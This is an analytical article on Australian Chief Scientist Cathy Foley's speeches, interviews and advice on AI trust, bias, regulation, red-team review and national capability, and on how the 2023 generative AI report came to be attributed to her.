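# Cathy Foley's public statements on AI regulation, risk and governance

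## Foley's role as Chief Scientist and the 2023 generative AI report

Cathy Foley is an Australian physicist who served as Australia's Chief Scientist, the government's independent science adviser, from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound in response to a request, became a public issue about halfway through her term, when the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Foley spoke about AI before and after the launch, in speeches, in interviews and at Senate Estimates, the regular hearings where Australian senators question ministers and officials about spending and administration. People also quote a March 2023 expert report on generative AI as hers, though its lead authors were four other people.

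Foley is a solid-state physicist. She earned her doctorate at Macquarie University in Sydney with work on the semiconductor indium nitride, then joined the national science agency, CSIRO, in 1985 and worked on superconducting sensors that help miners find ore. She became CSIRO's chief scientist in 2018, and Scott Morrison's Coalition government later chose her as Australia's Chief Scientist. Her initial brief was general. In March 2021, as Campus Morning Mail reported in *Chief Scientist on her brief from government*, she told the National Press Club that the Prime Minister wanted her to bring industry and researchers together, and that the industry minister, Karen Andrews, wanted science to be central to policy. She stayed on when Anthony Albanese's Labor government took office in May 2022. After her term, the government appointed her to CSIRO's board for three years.

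### The office and the Council

The Prime Minister appoints the Chief Scientist, who draws up a workplan in consultation with the science minister. *The role of Australia's Chief Scientist*, published by the Office of the Chief Scientist during Foley's term, described three channels for her advice: directly to government, through a national council, and through the boards and committees she sat on. She could also have evidence commissioned and speak in public, which she did at more than 300 events. She had no power to make or enforce rules or to keep a product off the market.

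Foley was an independent adviser, but the Office of the Chief Scientist is staffed by public servants and sits inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was also working on AI regulation. The minister now also gives the Chief Scientist a letter of expectations, according to the office's current description of the job, *Role of Australia's Chief Scientist*. These arrangements do not oblige an adviser to agree with the minister, but they give her good reason to disagree in private. Some of Foley's advice to government remains unpublished, so her public remarks on regulation are only part of what she told ministers.

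Foley did not run AI policy within government either. Officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet prepared briefing notes for the May 2023 Estimates hearings, released as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023). If a senator asked who led on AI, the prepared answer was that no single agency did. The industry department coordinated advice on critical technologies, which included AI, through the Critical Technologies Hub. Foley led the science "node", one of three that supported the hub; the others covered economics and national security. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* also lists six agencies with AI policy work under way, including the industry department, Home Affairs and CSIRO, but not the Chief Scientist.

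The National Science and Technology Council advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science. The Prime Minister chairs it, the science minister is deputy chair, and the other members are the head of CSIRO, six to eight outside experts, and the Chief Scientist as executive officer. The executive officer has less authority over content than the title may suggest. Under the Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council Terms of Reference*, the executive officer makes sure the work program gets done, provides the secretariat, develops the agendas and, at most twice a year, chairs a meeting if the Prime Minister and science minister are both away. The outside experts decide how to deliver the work program and give "close guidance and oversight" to the reports the Council commissions. At least one of them sponsors each item on the program. The Chief Scientist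 may also contribute as an expert, but the terms do not require it. When a minister asks for advice, the chair or deputy chair decides whether the Council will take up the request.

### How much of her term went to AI

Very little of Foley's published work was about AI. The Office of the Chief Scientist's *Activity report of Australia's Chief Scientist 2021–2024* (2025) lists 36 of her published speeches. Two have AI in the title: "My right to be me: Navigating the landscape of artificial intelligence and digital technologies", from October 2021, and "Building trust in AI", which she gave to a meeting of engineering academy presidents in Kyoto in October 2023. Seven have "quantum" in the title or event name.

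| Year | Published speeches | AI in the title | "Quantum" in title or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 2 | 7 |

Titles are a crude measure, because a speaker can spend ten minutes on AI in a talk called something else. The list also leaves out interviews and parliamentary evidence, and covers at most about one in eight of the events at which she spoke. Still, the rest of the activity report also gives AI little prominence. Quantum technology has its own section among the highlights of her term, but AI does not. Foley led the development of Australia's first National Quantum Strategy, chaired the committee that advised on it, and held nine workshops to introduce quantum researchers to industries from sport to logistics. The Office of the Chief Scientist names semiconductors, critical minerals processing,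 batteries, robotics and vaccine manufacturing as critical technologies she advised on, but does not name AI. Of the 12 publications from her term, only the generative AI report is about AI, and other people wrote it.

AI was a minor topic in Foley's other work as Chief Scientist. She discussed it with the chief science advisers of the United States, Canada, Britain and New Zealand in Ottawa in 2024, and it came up in the forum she chaired for the chief scientists of the Australian states and territories. She and her counterparts from the United States, India and Japan also supported AI-engage, a collaboration on farming technology. In her foreword to the activity report, she recalled that neither quantum nor AI was in the public eye when she began, and observed that generative AI had since become "a common workplace tool". She then spent a paragraph on quantum and did not mention AI again.

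Foley spoke about AI as a senior science adviser who was often asked about it but worked mainly on other things. Her remarks are useful because few people in Australia had better access to both researchers and ministers. They don't set out a full doctrine of AI regulation, which is probably one reason readers looking for one have turned to the 2023 report instead.

### The rapid response report

The report came out of the government's rush to respond to ChatGPT. Foley said at Davos in January 2023 that she expected a request for a report on AI (Public Spectrum, *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT*). In February, during Parliament's first sitting fortnight of the year, the industry department sent its minister, Ed Husic, an "Urgent" briefing calling for a rapid response on ChatGPT, according to emails Capital Brief obtained under freedom of information law (*How ChatGPT set off alarm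 bells inside the Albanese government*, 2023). Husic made his request to the Council the same month. He revealed this at the National Press Club in March, saying he had asked "quietly, about a month ago" (Brookes, *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*). As the Council's deputy chair, Husic was also one of the two people who could decide whether it would take up a minister's question.

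The minister asked for a rapid response report, in which experts quickly summarise the evidence on a minister's question, normally without making recommendations. The Council commissioned it from the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which brought in the academies of the humanities, of science, and of technological sciences and engineering. The lead authors were Professors Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. Bell, then director of the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University, headed the work and was one of the Council's outside experts. It made sense to find the other authors outside the Council because it is a general science body. The three members it gained the following year came from nuclear physics, health and epidemiology, as InnovationAus reported in *National science council fills vacancies with three new members*. Three of the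 four lead authors were fellows of the humanities academy and two were fellows of the technological sciences and engineering academy (Bell belonged to both), a mix that suited a question about society as well as software.

*Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) addresses two questions. The first concerned the opportunities and risks of large language models and multimodal foundation models over the next two, five and ten years. Large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text; multimodal models also handle images, sound or other material. The second question concerned examples of what other advanced economies had done about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Neither question covered what Australia should do. Husic had described the work more broadly at the Press Club, saying he wanted the Council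 to think through "how government should respond", but the report does not set out a regulatory program.

Other countries still had little AI policy to survey. In May 2023, notes by officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cited a European Union bill that would base legal duties on a system's risk, Canada's first AI bill, a voluntary risk framework in the United States and a British consultation. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a ban on ChatGPT on 31 March, a week after the date on the Australian report.

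Bell's presentation to the Council on 29 March is the best short guide to the risks the authors thought important. The Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council 15th meeting* (2023) records that she drew attention to the business models behind generative AI, ethical questions, and possible problems with the transparency of data sources. If a company does not disclose what text went into a model, an outsider has trouble checking whether the text was accurate or balanced, or whether its owners had agreed to its use. Members then discussed productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation. Foley was at the meeting, but she spoke about the Council's work plan and the national science priorities, on which she had been consulting around the country.

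Bell and colleagues warned that a small number of large multinational companies, most of them American, held the resources that generative AI depends on, and they treated this concentration as a risk to Australia. They also judged that Australia had real ability in computer vision, robotics and the study of AI's social effects and governance, but was relatively weak in the fundamental work behind large language models. These two problems compound each other, because a country that cannot build such models has to take them from the few firms that can, largely on those firms' terms, and with few specialists of its own it will struggle even to judge what it is buying. Australians discuss this as a question of sovereign capability, meaning a country's ability to build, run or judge a technology with its own people and resources. The judgement of Australia's abilities in early 2023 is hard to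 fault, but a summary that experts put together in weeks could not settle how much capability the country needed, or at what price.

### Whose findings they are

The report is dated 24 March 2023, but Husic did not release it until 1 June, together with his department's discussion paper on AI regulation. In the announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the report the Council's paper. The academies called it "an independent report" in ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023). They also asserted there, without giving evidence, that emerging technologies including AI would create more jobs than were lost. That forecast is the academies' own and not a finding of Bell's team.

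Others attributed the report to Foley from the day it came out. The opposition Coalition's press release of 1 June, *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023), welcomed it as the Chief Scientist's. Cowell Clarke's *Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients, also described it as the Chief Scientist's. In *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ABC television interviewer told Husic that "Australia's chief scientist" had led it. Even the repository of Bell's university lists the report, *Generative AI*, under the Office of the Chief Scientist and does not mention Bell.

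The 2023 generative AI report includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Australian Government or of the Chief Scientist. Readers could understandably attribute its views to Foley, because her office was the Council's secretariat, the report is on the Chief Scientist's website, and her activity report lists it among the publications of her term. But a journalist who writes that Foley warned of American dominance in AI, based only on this report, attributes Bell's words to her. The same applies to the report's judgement that Australia is weak in language models. Foley may well have agreed with both, and the disclaimer is not evidence that she didn't, but showing that she held either view requires a speech, interview or hearing in which she said so.

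The Council's advice to the government is a third, separate document. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist, the Council sent such advice with each of the five reports it published during Foley's term, but the list of her publications includes no such advice on generative AI. Foley was a member of the Council and could contribute as an expert. If she gave ministers a view on generative AI in March 2023, it is more likely to be in that advice than in the report often attributed to her.

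## Benefits, risks and public trust

Foley's main argument about AI is that it can do a great deal of good, but only if people accept it, and that they will accept it when they trust it. She argues that they will trust it if developers and governments put particular safeguards in place. This argument runs through two of her published speeches. She gave the first, the Ninian Stephen Law Program Oration, online to the University of Melbourne on 21 October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. In that speech, which the Office of the Chief Scientist published as *My right to be me*, she called public trust "critical to enable acceptance and uptake of the technology". In the second, *Building trust in AI*, a video address to the Kyoto meeting on 2 October 2023, she said the benefits of AI "will only be realised if we can build public trust".

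Foley's claim that AI can bring benefits is easy to accept. In Melbourne she credited AI with helping to raise the alarm about COVID-19, track its spread and speed up the search for vaccines. In Kyoto she added diagnostics and new materials for the energy transition. But her best examples are the uses that depend least on public trust, because specialists can use AI for most of this work without the public noticing. The uses that worried her were in hiring, lending and policing, where people feel the effects directly.

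### Trust and uptake

Australians have since taken up AI in large numbers but trust it very little. In *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026), the analyst firm Telsyte put the number of users at 17.4 million by May 2026, or 77% of people aged 16 and over, up by more than 6 million from June 2025. This is a generous count because it includes AI features built into phones. Only 35% of Australians in the same study trusted technology companies to use their data responsibly. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 1,504 adults in March 2026 and found that only 4% considered AI companies trustworthy (*Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey*, 2026). Foley was wrong if she meant that people would not use AI until they trusted it.

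Comparisons between countries give Foley's position more support. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported on a survey of 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI systems and 80% used them regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Trust and use rise together, but this doesn't show which causes the other. People who get more out of AI may come to trust it because they use it.

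Use is also a poor measure of acceptance. In the OAIC's survey, 52% of respondents said they agreed to share personal information because they might otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities. Use also does not guarantee the benefits Foley had in mind. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of Australian employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, and 59% had made mistakes because of it.

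Her argument works better for AI that somebody else chooses to use on you. People who distrust a chatbot can close it, just as shoppers can avoid buying genetically modified food, which she compared with AI in 2022. A loan applicant can't opt out of the bank's model so easily, and has to object through complaints, courts or votes. Only 25% of people in the OAIC's survey accepted automated decisions about eligibility or risk, such as loan approvals. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 69% of Australians chose strict rules when they had to choose between strict and minimal ones. Minderoo did the research for a campaign for safe AI, but the result is consistent with the OAIC's. In 2021, Foley called this kind of permission "social licence".

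The last step, that safeguards produce trust, has some survey support. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of Australians said they would be more willing to trust AI with assurances such as monitoring for accuracy and adherence to international standards. But this is easy to say in a survey, and millions of people have started using AI without waiting for the assurances.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called seeking more trust "a stupid aim". She wanted "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy", and gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. Most of this criticism does not apply to Foley, because she asked for changes to AI systems and the industry that builds them rather than a campaign to reassure the public. But she judged those changes by the confidence they would create,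 and people can be confident in a bad system. Her lists of principles also omit accuracy. A diverse team could build a model that protects privacy and publishes its data but is wrong too often to use.

Most people can't check an AI system, so they have to rely on someone who can. One of the 275 Australians surveyed for *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) had little trust in medical AI but wrote that "I trust healthcare providers to choose AI technology that is ethical". That trust is reasonable only if providers can find out whether the technology is ethical. Auditors can give people reasons to trust or distrust a system, and in Melbourne Foley was "keen to hear more" about auditing algorithms and making their assumptions public. This is probably the most useful suggestion in either speech.

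### The right to be me

In the Melbourne oration, Foley used social media as a warning. People had adopted it for fun and only later discovered the bullying, fake news and loss of privacy. "We didn't get the checks and balances in place first," she said, and she expected AI, machine learning and quantum technology to amplify the dangers. She illustrated the privacy problem with the fitness app her husband used to record his runs. She would happily share such data with her doctor but would be "appalled" if an insurer or employer got hold of it. The data is the same in each case, so the risk depends on who uses it and for what. Australians largely agree with her, and 93% told the OAIC in 2026 that it was not fair and reasonable to use personal information to train AI.

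She then discussed predictions by AI systems, which learn from incomplete records of the past. She cited work by the Australian Human Rights Commission on models that estimate whether a customer will repay a loan. If a bank has lent little to some group, its records contain few examples of that group's members repaying, and a model trained on those records may rate a new applicant from the group badly, whatever her own finances. Foley said women, Indigenous people and young people were the most likely to suffer. She therefore argued, as in her title, that digital models should respect her "right to be me". She wanted them to deal with "Actual, unique me. Not an approximation of me filled with assumptions."

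Bias and being treated as an average are separate complaints that need different remedies. Bias is an error, and better data can reduce it. But even a perfectly unbiased model estimates what someone will do from what similar people have done. Human loan officers generalise about people too. A right never to be approximated would rule out nearly all statistical prediction, including much of the medical AI that Foley praised in the same speech. Her claim is easier to defend as a more modest right to correct the record and to have a person consider your circumstances before a decision becomes final.

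Foley said the first step towards the "right to be me" was a digital workforce "diverse in culture, sex, gender, age and life experiences". This remedy fits the first complaint better than the second, because a diverse team may notice that its data leaves out people like some of its members, but its model will still work with averages. She added the principles of transparency and accountability, and referred her audience to the government's AI Ethics Framework. She also mentioned the Human Rights Commission's proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner, without saying whether she supported it.

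### Job interviews and domestic violence

The oration contains two test cases. Foley was "frankly horrified" that companies were using AI to interview job candidates, and said that no AI program should do so, which she called "an easy judgement". Her second case was the use of AI to predict who might commit domestic violence again. She had read a study suggesting that machine learning might do this better than people, and saw that police could use it to step in early. But bias worried her here too, and she offered no firm advice because it was "not immediately clear" to her that the problems could be solved.

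She did not name the study. One that fits her description is *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which used records from Greater Manchester Police in England. Officers there ask the victim 27 standard questions and then grade the risk. Among the test cases that led to a reported violent or sexual offence within a year, officers had graded 88.8% below "high" risk. Of the cases they graded as high risk, 84.4% led to no such report. Machine learning did better, and did best when it used the two-year criminal histories of the people involved.

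Those histories can also introduce bias. A model trained on arrests may predict too much abuse in groups that police arrest disproportionately, as Route Fifty's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) explained. The Manchester researchers could count only repeat offences that somebody reported. A month before Foley spoke, *QLD police will use AI to 'predict' domestic violence before it happens* (Douglas and Fitzgerald, 2021) criticised a planned trial in Queensland, in which police would visit people the system rated as high risk before they had committed any new crime.

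Foley found it easy to reject AI job interviews but harder to judge police predictions of domestic violence. She said she rejected the interviews because they were another route to uneven treatment, but that objection is at least as strong against police predictions, where an error can bring officers to an innocent man's door or leave a woman in danger. The size of the benefit better explains why she treated the cases differently. Predicting violence might prevent serious injury, while an automated interview mainly saves an employer time. Foley said the domestic violence case focused the mind on "risk and reward". She may also have objected to replacing the human conversation, since she exempted software that only sorts applications.

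She singled out interviews partly for reasons of class. She argued that employers would use AI mostly to fill lower-skilled jobs, because "personal contacts are the currency of the rich". The best evidence on AI interviews comes from such jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants who spoke to an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer than those who spoke to a human recruiter, and that the people hired were no less productive. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the experiment covered about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, though about 7% of the AI interviews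 had technical faults.

This doesn't refute Foley, because higher average success can hide worse treatment of some groups, and well-connected people still avoid the AI. She was also speaking about the much cruder systems of 2021. But many of the people she wanted to protect chose the AI, so the judgement seems harder than she thought.

Foley perhaps should have been more wary of using software to sort job applications, since it can reject a candidate before any person has seen the application. Sheard (2025), in *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem*, warned that screening and shortlisting systems could deepen discrimination against women, older workers and people with disability. The study is based on interviews with 18 human resources professionals, so it can show how discrimination might happen but not how often. By 2024 Foley had moved in the same direction, and her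 own example of AI bias was software that screens job applications.

### From Melbourne to Kyoto

In Kyoto, Foley named transparency, privacy and diversity as the keys to trust. She had discussed privacy through an anecdote in Melbourne, but now treated it as a principle and gave a reason that goes beyond data theft. "A private life allows us to make mistakes and to reflect," she said, and so to learn. She also broadened what she meant by diversity, from mostly the people who build AI to a digital world that "reflects who we really are", including its data. She no longer listed accountability separately, but said that transparency "drives" it.

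That last change weakened her position. Publishing how a lending model works may show a customer why the bank refused a loan, but somebody must also have the power to make the bank reconsider. In 2021 Foley had treated accountability as a separate problem and said its mechanisms were "not straightforward".

She also said in Kyoto that no one knows how ChatGPT works, but that "the inputs are known, and the instructions are known". The first part is roughly right, since engineers understand how to train a large language model but can't fully trace why it gives a particular answer. The claim about inputs is wrong if she meant training data, at least for anyone outside OpenAI. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, described the data only as publicly available material and material licensed from others, and withheld how OpenAI had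 put the dataset together. Bell had raised the transparency of data sources with the National Science and Technology Council that same month, with Foley present.

Foley's next point was that knowing the inputs and the system's design lets people put its answers in context. The request a user types is not enough for that, so it is probably not the input she meant. In 2021 she described deep learning more accurately, saying that "we don't even have visibility of the way algorithms are working" or of the data they use. The mistake matters because transparency was one of her three keys, and she credited the best-known AI product with transparency it did not have.

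### Misinformation and the Council's reports

Foley told the Kyoto meeting that misinformation and digital manipulation threatened social cohesion and people's "shared understanding of reality". She said people feared for their jobs, the arts and democracy, and that she shared their concerns. She called the arts "our most cherished human capability". Her three keys do little about these fears. A propagandist making fake videos will not follow a transparency code, and an illustrator can lose work to a model even if a diverse team built it and protected people's privacy. The keys address the Melbourne problem, unfair decisions about individuals, much better than the dangers she put first in Kyoto.

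The National Science and Technology Council took up misinformation in 2024, while Foley was its executive officer. At her last meeting, on 21 November 2024, the Council heard only "early insights" from the researchers it had commissioned. It published the work as a synthesis and four supporting reports on 2 April 2026, more than a year after Foley left office. The Australian Greens welcomed the reports the same day in *Greens welcome Australian Chief Scientist reports on strengthening mis and disinformation resilience* (2026).

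The Council accepted that regulation might be necessary but chose to study how people could become harder to mislead. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Information resilience* (2026), people tend to assume that new information is true and find it more credible each time they see it. The synthesis recommends media literacy at every age, and suggests that sleep, exercise, social contact and local institutions such as libraries can help. It mentions AI in only one sentence, which states that AI and social media have increased the coverage, speed and impact of misinformation.

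In Melbourne Foley had put more of the blame on technology that arrived before its checks and balances. She had also described a Sydney doctor worn out by answering conspiracy theories with evidence, which didn't work on people whose views grew stronger each time they aired them online. Teaching people to judge sources before they meet a falsehood is a sensible response to that problem, but it leaves the online platforms unchanged. The Greens welcomed the reports and also asked for legal duties on platforms. They attributed the findings to "Australia's Chief Scientist", as others had done with the generative AI report, but other researchers wrote the supporting reports. Platow, Hirst and colleagues (2026), for example, wrote *Information resilience*, the report on social cohesion, trust and democracy.

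### Q+A and the question of control

Foley appeared on the ABC television program Q+A on Monday 18 March 2024, in an episode advertised as "Artificial intelligence: satan or saviour?", according to TV Tonight's *Q+A* (2024). The panel also included Nadia Lee, whose company ThatsMyFace detects malicious content. Women's Agenda's *'It's not sentient, it's not magic'* names both women in its headline but attributes the quotation to Foley. Foley told viewers that AI was "a set of computer programs" that worked by looking at statistics. Lee was also optimistic about AI, and argued that regulators first had to define which content counted as malicious.

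Foley also said that night that AI was biased, partly because a narrow group, "usually people who are males in Silicon Valley", had done much of the development. She added that AI used so much energy that supply would limit its growth.

The host, Patricia Karvelas, then asked about the risk of AI becoming "smarter than us". Foley replied that people had to design AI with guardrails, and recalled the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. She addressed how governments might agree on limits, but not whether engineers could keep a very capable system within them. Her remark that AI is not sentient doesn't settle this either, because a program without feelings can still pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

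She had come close to the subject once before, in Melbourne, when she said that transparency, accountability and diversity would help ensure "that we don't get HAL taking over the cockpit", a reference to the ship's computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She also asked, without answering, what to make of AI that creates its own AI. In Kyoto she said only that estimates of the risk from current and future systems varied from person to person. Neither speech, nor Women's Agenda's account of the broadcast, includes any explanation from her of how people might lose control of an AI system or how likely that was. She did not discuss whether AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or the market power of a few American companies, which Bell's team had treated as a risk to Australia.

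## Regulation, safeguards and national expertise

Foley wanted governments to regulate AI, and said so before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022 she spoke by video to ATxSG, a technology conference in Singapore. Her theme was again public trust, but she also discussed the power of the companies that hold the data, which she had not raised in her Melbourne and Kyoto speeches. *ATxSG 2022* (Wodecki, 2022) reported her view that the larger technology firms had "an extraordinary amount of power" because they could collect so much data. She said regulation would be needed to make the playing field more even.

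She also wanted people to understand how AI systems reach decisions, and developers to maintain the quality of their algorithms. The aim about algorithm quality does not appear in her other lists of principles. She thought laws should protect the public from harm without stifling innovation, consumers should control their own data, and countries should align their approaches. She was also concerned about people using AI systems remotely through the cloud. Wodecki did not report her reason, but remote access makes national rules harder to enforce because the company and its computers may both be abroad.

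These aims can conflict, and Foley didn't say which should take priority. For example, a law requiring every lender to test its AI for bias and publish the results would protect borrowers. But big banks could afford to comply more easily than start-ups, so the law might entrench the large firms whose power worried her. Parliament could exempt small lenders, but then their customers would lose the protection.

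Consumer control of data is the most concrete of Foley's proposals. Wodecki linked it to Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets customers tell their bank to send their account records to an accredited competitor. The competitor can then offer them a better loan without having spent years collecting data about them. This helps smaller firms, but in 2022 the scheme covered banking and was about to extend to energy. It did not cover the searches, posts and photographs that give the largest technology companies their advantage, and it gave people no say over the use of their writing to train large language models.

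Alignment between countries is a practical aim for Australia, a small market that imports much of its AI. A foreign developer is more likely to follow Australian rules if they resemble the rules in larger markets. Foley told the Singapore conference that partnerships mattered as well as signatures on statements of principle. In Kyoto the next year, she welcomed the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries were working on common rules for advanced AI. Australia is not a G7 member, so aligning with such rules may mean adopting what other countries have written.

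### The example of genetically modified food

Foley warned in Singapore that getting regulation wrong could destroy public trust, citing attempts to introduce genetically modified food. Australia did regulate the technology, under a law that took effect in 2001 and set up a national Gene Technology Regulator to assess risks to human health and the environment. In 2003 the regulator approved genetically modified canola for commercial planting, but the main canola-growing states banned it, largely because they feared losing export customers. Victoria and New South Wales did not allow it until 2008. Wodecki explained, without attributing the point to Foley, that the 2001 scheme had not covered marketing and trade, which left the states free to restrict crops on those grounds.

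The example supports her belief that a technology can pass its safety tests and still fail to win acceptance. But it counts against her larger argument that safeguards produce trust, because Australia had a specialist regulator and many people remained wary. Some of them objected to things a safety assessment doesn't cover, such as corporate control of seed or the lack of a real choice at the supermarket. The example also leaves open what "getting it wrong" means, since supporters of the technology tend to blame overly cautious rules and opponents blame companies that moved too fast.

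The comparison with canola works best as an argument for aligning rules across jurisdictions. National approval was of little use to a canola grower whose state still banned the crop, and an AI developer facing different rules in every country would have a similar problem.

### Privacy, security and access

Foley returned to regulation that October in *The science that's shaping our future* (2022), a speech to public servants in Canberra. (The published heading says September, but she mentioned the previous week's Nobel Prizes, which are announced in October.) She said of AI and robotics that "the answers lie in preparation and regulation". She repeated that she was uncomfortable with AI in hiring and now said the same of criminal profiling, although a year earlier she had been undecided about using AI to predict domestic violence. She did not call for a ban on AI in hiring or criminal profiling.

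She was more specific about data, naming three principles: privacy, security and access. She said privacy was fundamental and that ticking "I consent" on a website should not change that. This is the closest she came to a legal rule. Many online services collect data after users tick a consent box without reading the terms. A law that followed her principle would set limits that customers could not waive. It would also go further than the consumer control she had recommended in June, since people who control their data can still agree to bad terms.

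Foley complained that private firms gathered personal data "like some insatiable machine" while researchers struggled to use large public datasets. She admired the UK Biobank, which holds detailed health records from half a million people and makes them available to researchers around the world. More sharing of this kind might also help universities and small companies compete, because they could train and test medical models without first collecting millions of records. But health records can reveal who someone is even after names are removed, so wider access requires stronger privacy rules.

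Her answer was for government to be more open. She told the public servants that they could not expect information from people without providing some themselves. She thought openness would build trust, which would create momentum towards the right regulations. In her Melbourne and Kyoto speeches, however, safeguards came first and trust was the result. Trust and safeguards may well reinforce each other, but the order matters to a patient deciding whether to share her records. If trust has to come first, the patient hands over her records before the protections exist, which is much like the mistake Foley thought people had made with social media.

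### "Almost like a red team"

Foley spoke to the *Australian Financial Review* at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's public release. The resulting article, *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly* (van Leeuwen, 2023), opened with her warning that the federal government might have to speed up its policymaking. "We haven't been ready for it," she said, according to the edited summary in Public Spectrum. She presented ChatGPT as an example of a private technology that people adopt faster than government can work out how to manage it.

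Foley was still confident that the government could cope, citing the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's regulator for online harm, and a report on AI ethics by the Human Rights Commissioner. The eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of material such as child abuse images, serious personal abuse and intimate pictures shared without consent, some of which is now AI-generated. But the office has no general power over a biased lending model or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Foley was presumably referring to the Human Rights Commission's 2021 report. If so, she was citing, as part of what Australia already had, a report in which the Commission proposed a new body, the AI Safety Commissioner that she mentioned in Melbourne.

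At Davos, Foley said responsible research should always have "a parallel path", run by people other than the researchers, because researchers are too excited and "want to push things through". These people would be "almost like a red team", asking how to make the technology safe and where to put its boundaries. A red team tests an organisation's plans or systems for weaknesses by attacking them as an enemy would. In AI, red teams typically try to make a model produce something harmful, such as instructions for a crime, so that the developer can fix the fault before release.

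Foley's version is broader than this. A red team can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question as well as a technical one. She seems to allow for this difference by saying "almost". Her reason for wanting outsiders is also good, and it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. People who have spent years building something want it to work, and they tend to test it in the ways they expect people to use it.

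Foley's proposal leaves out details it would need to be effective: who would appoint the reviewers, whether companies would have to give them access, and what would happen if they found a serious problem. A developer can hire a red team and release the product regardless of the team's findings. Foley described the idea as part of responsible research. A university ethics committee can stop a study from beginning, but no Australian committee had that power over ChatGPT, a commercial product from a foreign company.

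Australia has since set up a public body, the AI Safety Institute, that could do some of this work. In 2026 a Senate committee heard that the institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies overseas, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The responsible minister, Tim Ayres, said it would have comparable features and could address the risks. The budget matters because testing advanced models takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and reviewers who know much less than the developers will have to trust much of what the developers tell them.

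### Building AI and judging it

Foley often argued that Australia should make more of its own technology, but she seldom applied the argument to AI. She came closest in her first National Press Club address, on 17 March 2021. In *Achieving Impact from Australian science* (2021), she said that greater use of AI could add as much as $315 billion to the economy by 2030 if Australians had the right skills, businesses found and adopted AI tools, government created a suitable environment, and developers worked in a responsible, ethical and inclusive way.

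She gave no source for the $315 billion. It matches the headline figure of a 2018 study by the consultancy AlphaBeta for CSIRO, her former employer, but that study valued digital innovation of all kinds over a decade. If the number came from that study, it overstates what AI alone would add. Three of her four conditions concern skills, uptake and government support, so regulation had only a small place in her thinking about AI at the start of her term.

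Foley said the country needed people who could "design, develop and operate future technologies". She was talking about schools, which would be a slow remedy because a child who started school that year would finish in 2033, three years after the date in her forecast. In the same speech, she used the phrase "sovereign capability" when discussing manufacturing.

In the Melbourne oration that October, Foley also hoped a new university program would help lawmakers and policymakers understand AI "to a sophisticated level", according to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Building public trust in a landscape of artificial intelligence and digital technologies*. She praised the university's centre for AI and digital ethics for combining technical, legal and social expertise. In Kyoto she said Australia was well placed to get the guardrails right because of its strengths in "standards, governance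 and inclusivity", but gave no examples. Even with those strengths, regulators need expertise in large language models to tell whether a company has followed the rules, and Bell's team had judged that expertise relatively weak in Australia.

The rest of Foley's case for national capability was mostly about inventions that Australia had failed to exploit. At the Press Club she described her doctoral work on indium nitride, which she published but did not take further. A Japanese team later worked out how to make white lighting from this family of materials and won a Nobel Prize. She wanted Australia to stop losing its discoveries to other countries. This argument suits quantum technology, where Australian researchers had received more than 20 years of organised investment, but it doesn't suit large language models very well, because Australia was mainly a customer for them and had not invented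 them.

In her October 2022 speech, Foley told public servants that Australia could wait for new technology and be "a valued customer", or it could "be in the game". She applied this choice to biotechnology, quantum technology and AI. But when she described Australia's strengths, she named its quantum researchers and start-ups, while for AI she discussed only uses and safeguards.

Foley did not mention AI in *A time to commit*, a speech to an industry forum on 19 October 2023, although she had spoken about it to the Kyoto meeting 17 days earlier. She argued that Australia spread itself too thinly and should pick specialities and pursue them at scale. In quantum technology, she said, Australia was 60% above the world average for excellence but 30% below it for specialisation. She also listed opportunities in robotics, automation, biotechnology and photonics, and asked for regulation that could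 adapt quickly. If Australia should build on its existing strengths, as she argued, it would probably do better to apply AI to mining or medicine than to build its own rival to ChatGPT, though she did not draw that conclusion herself.

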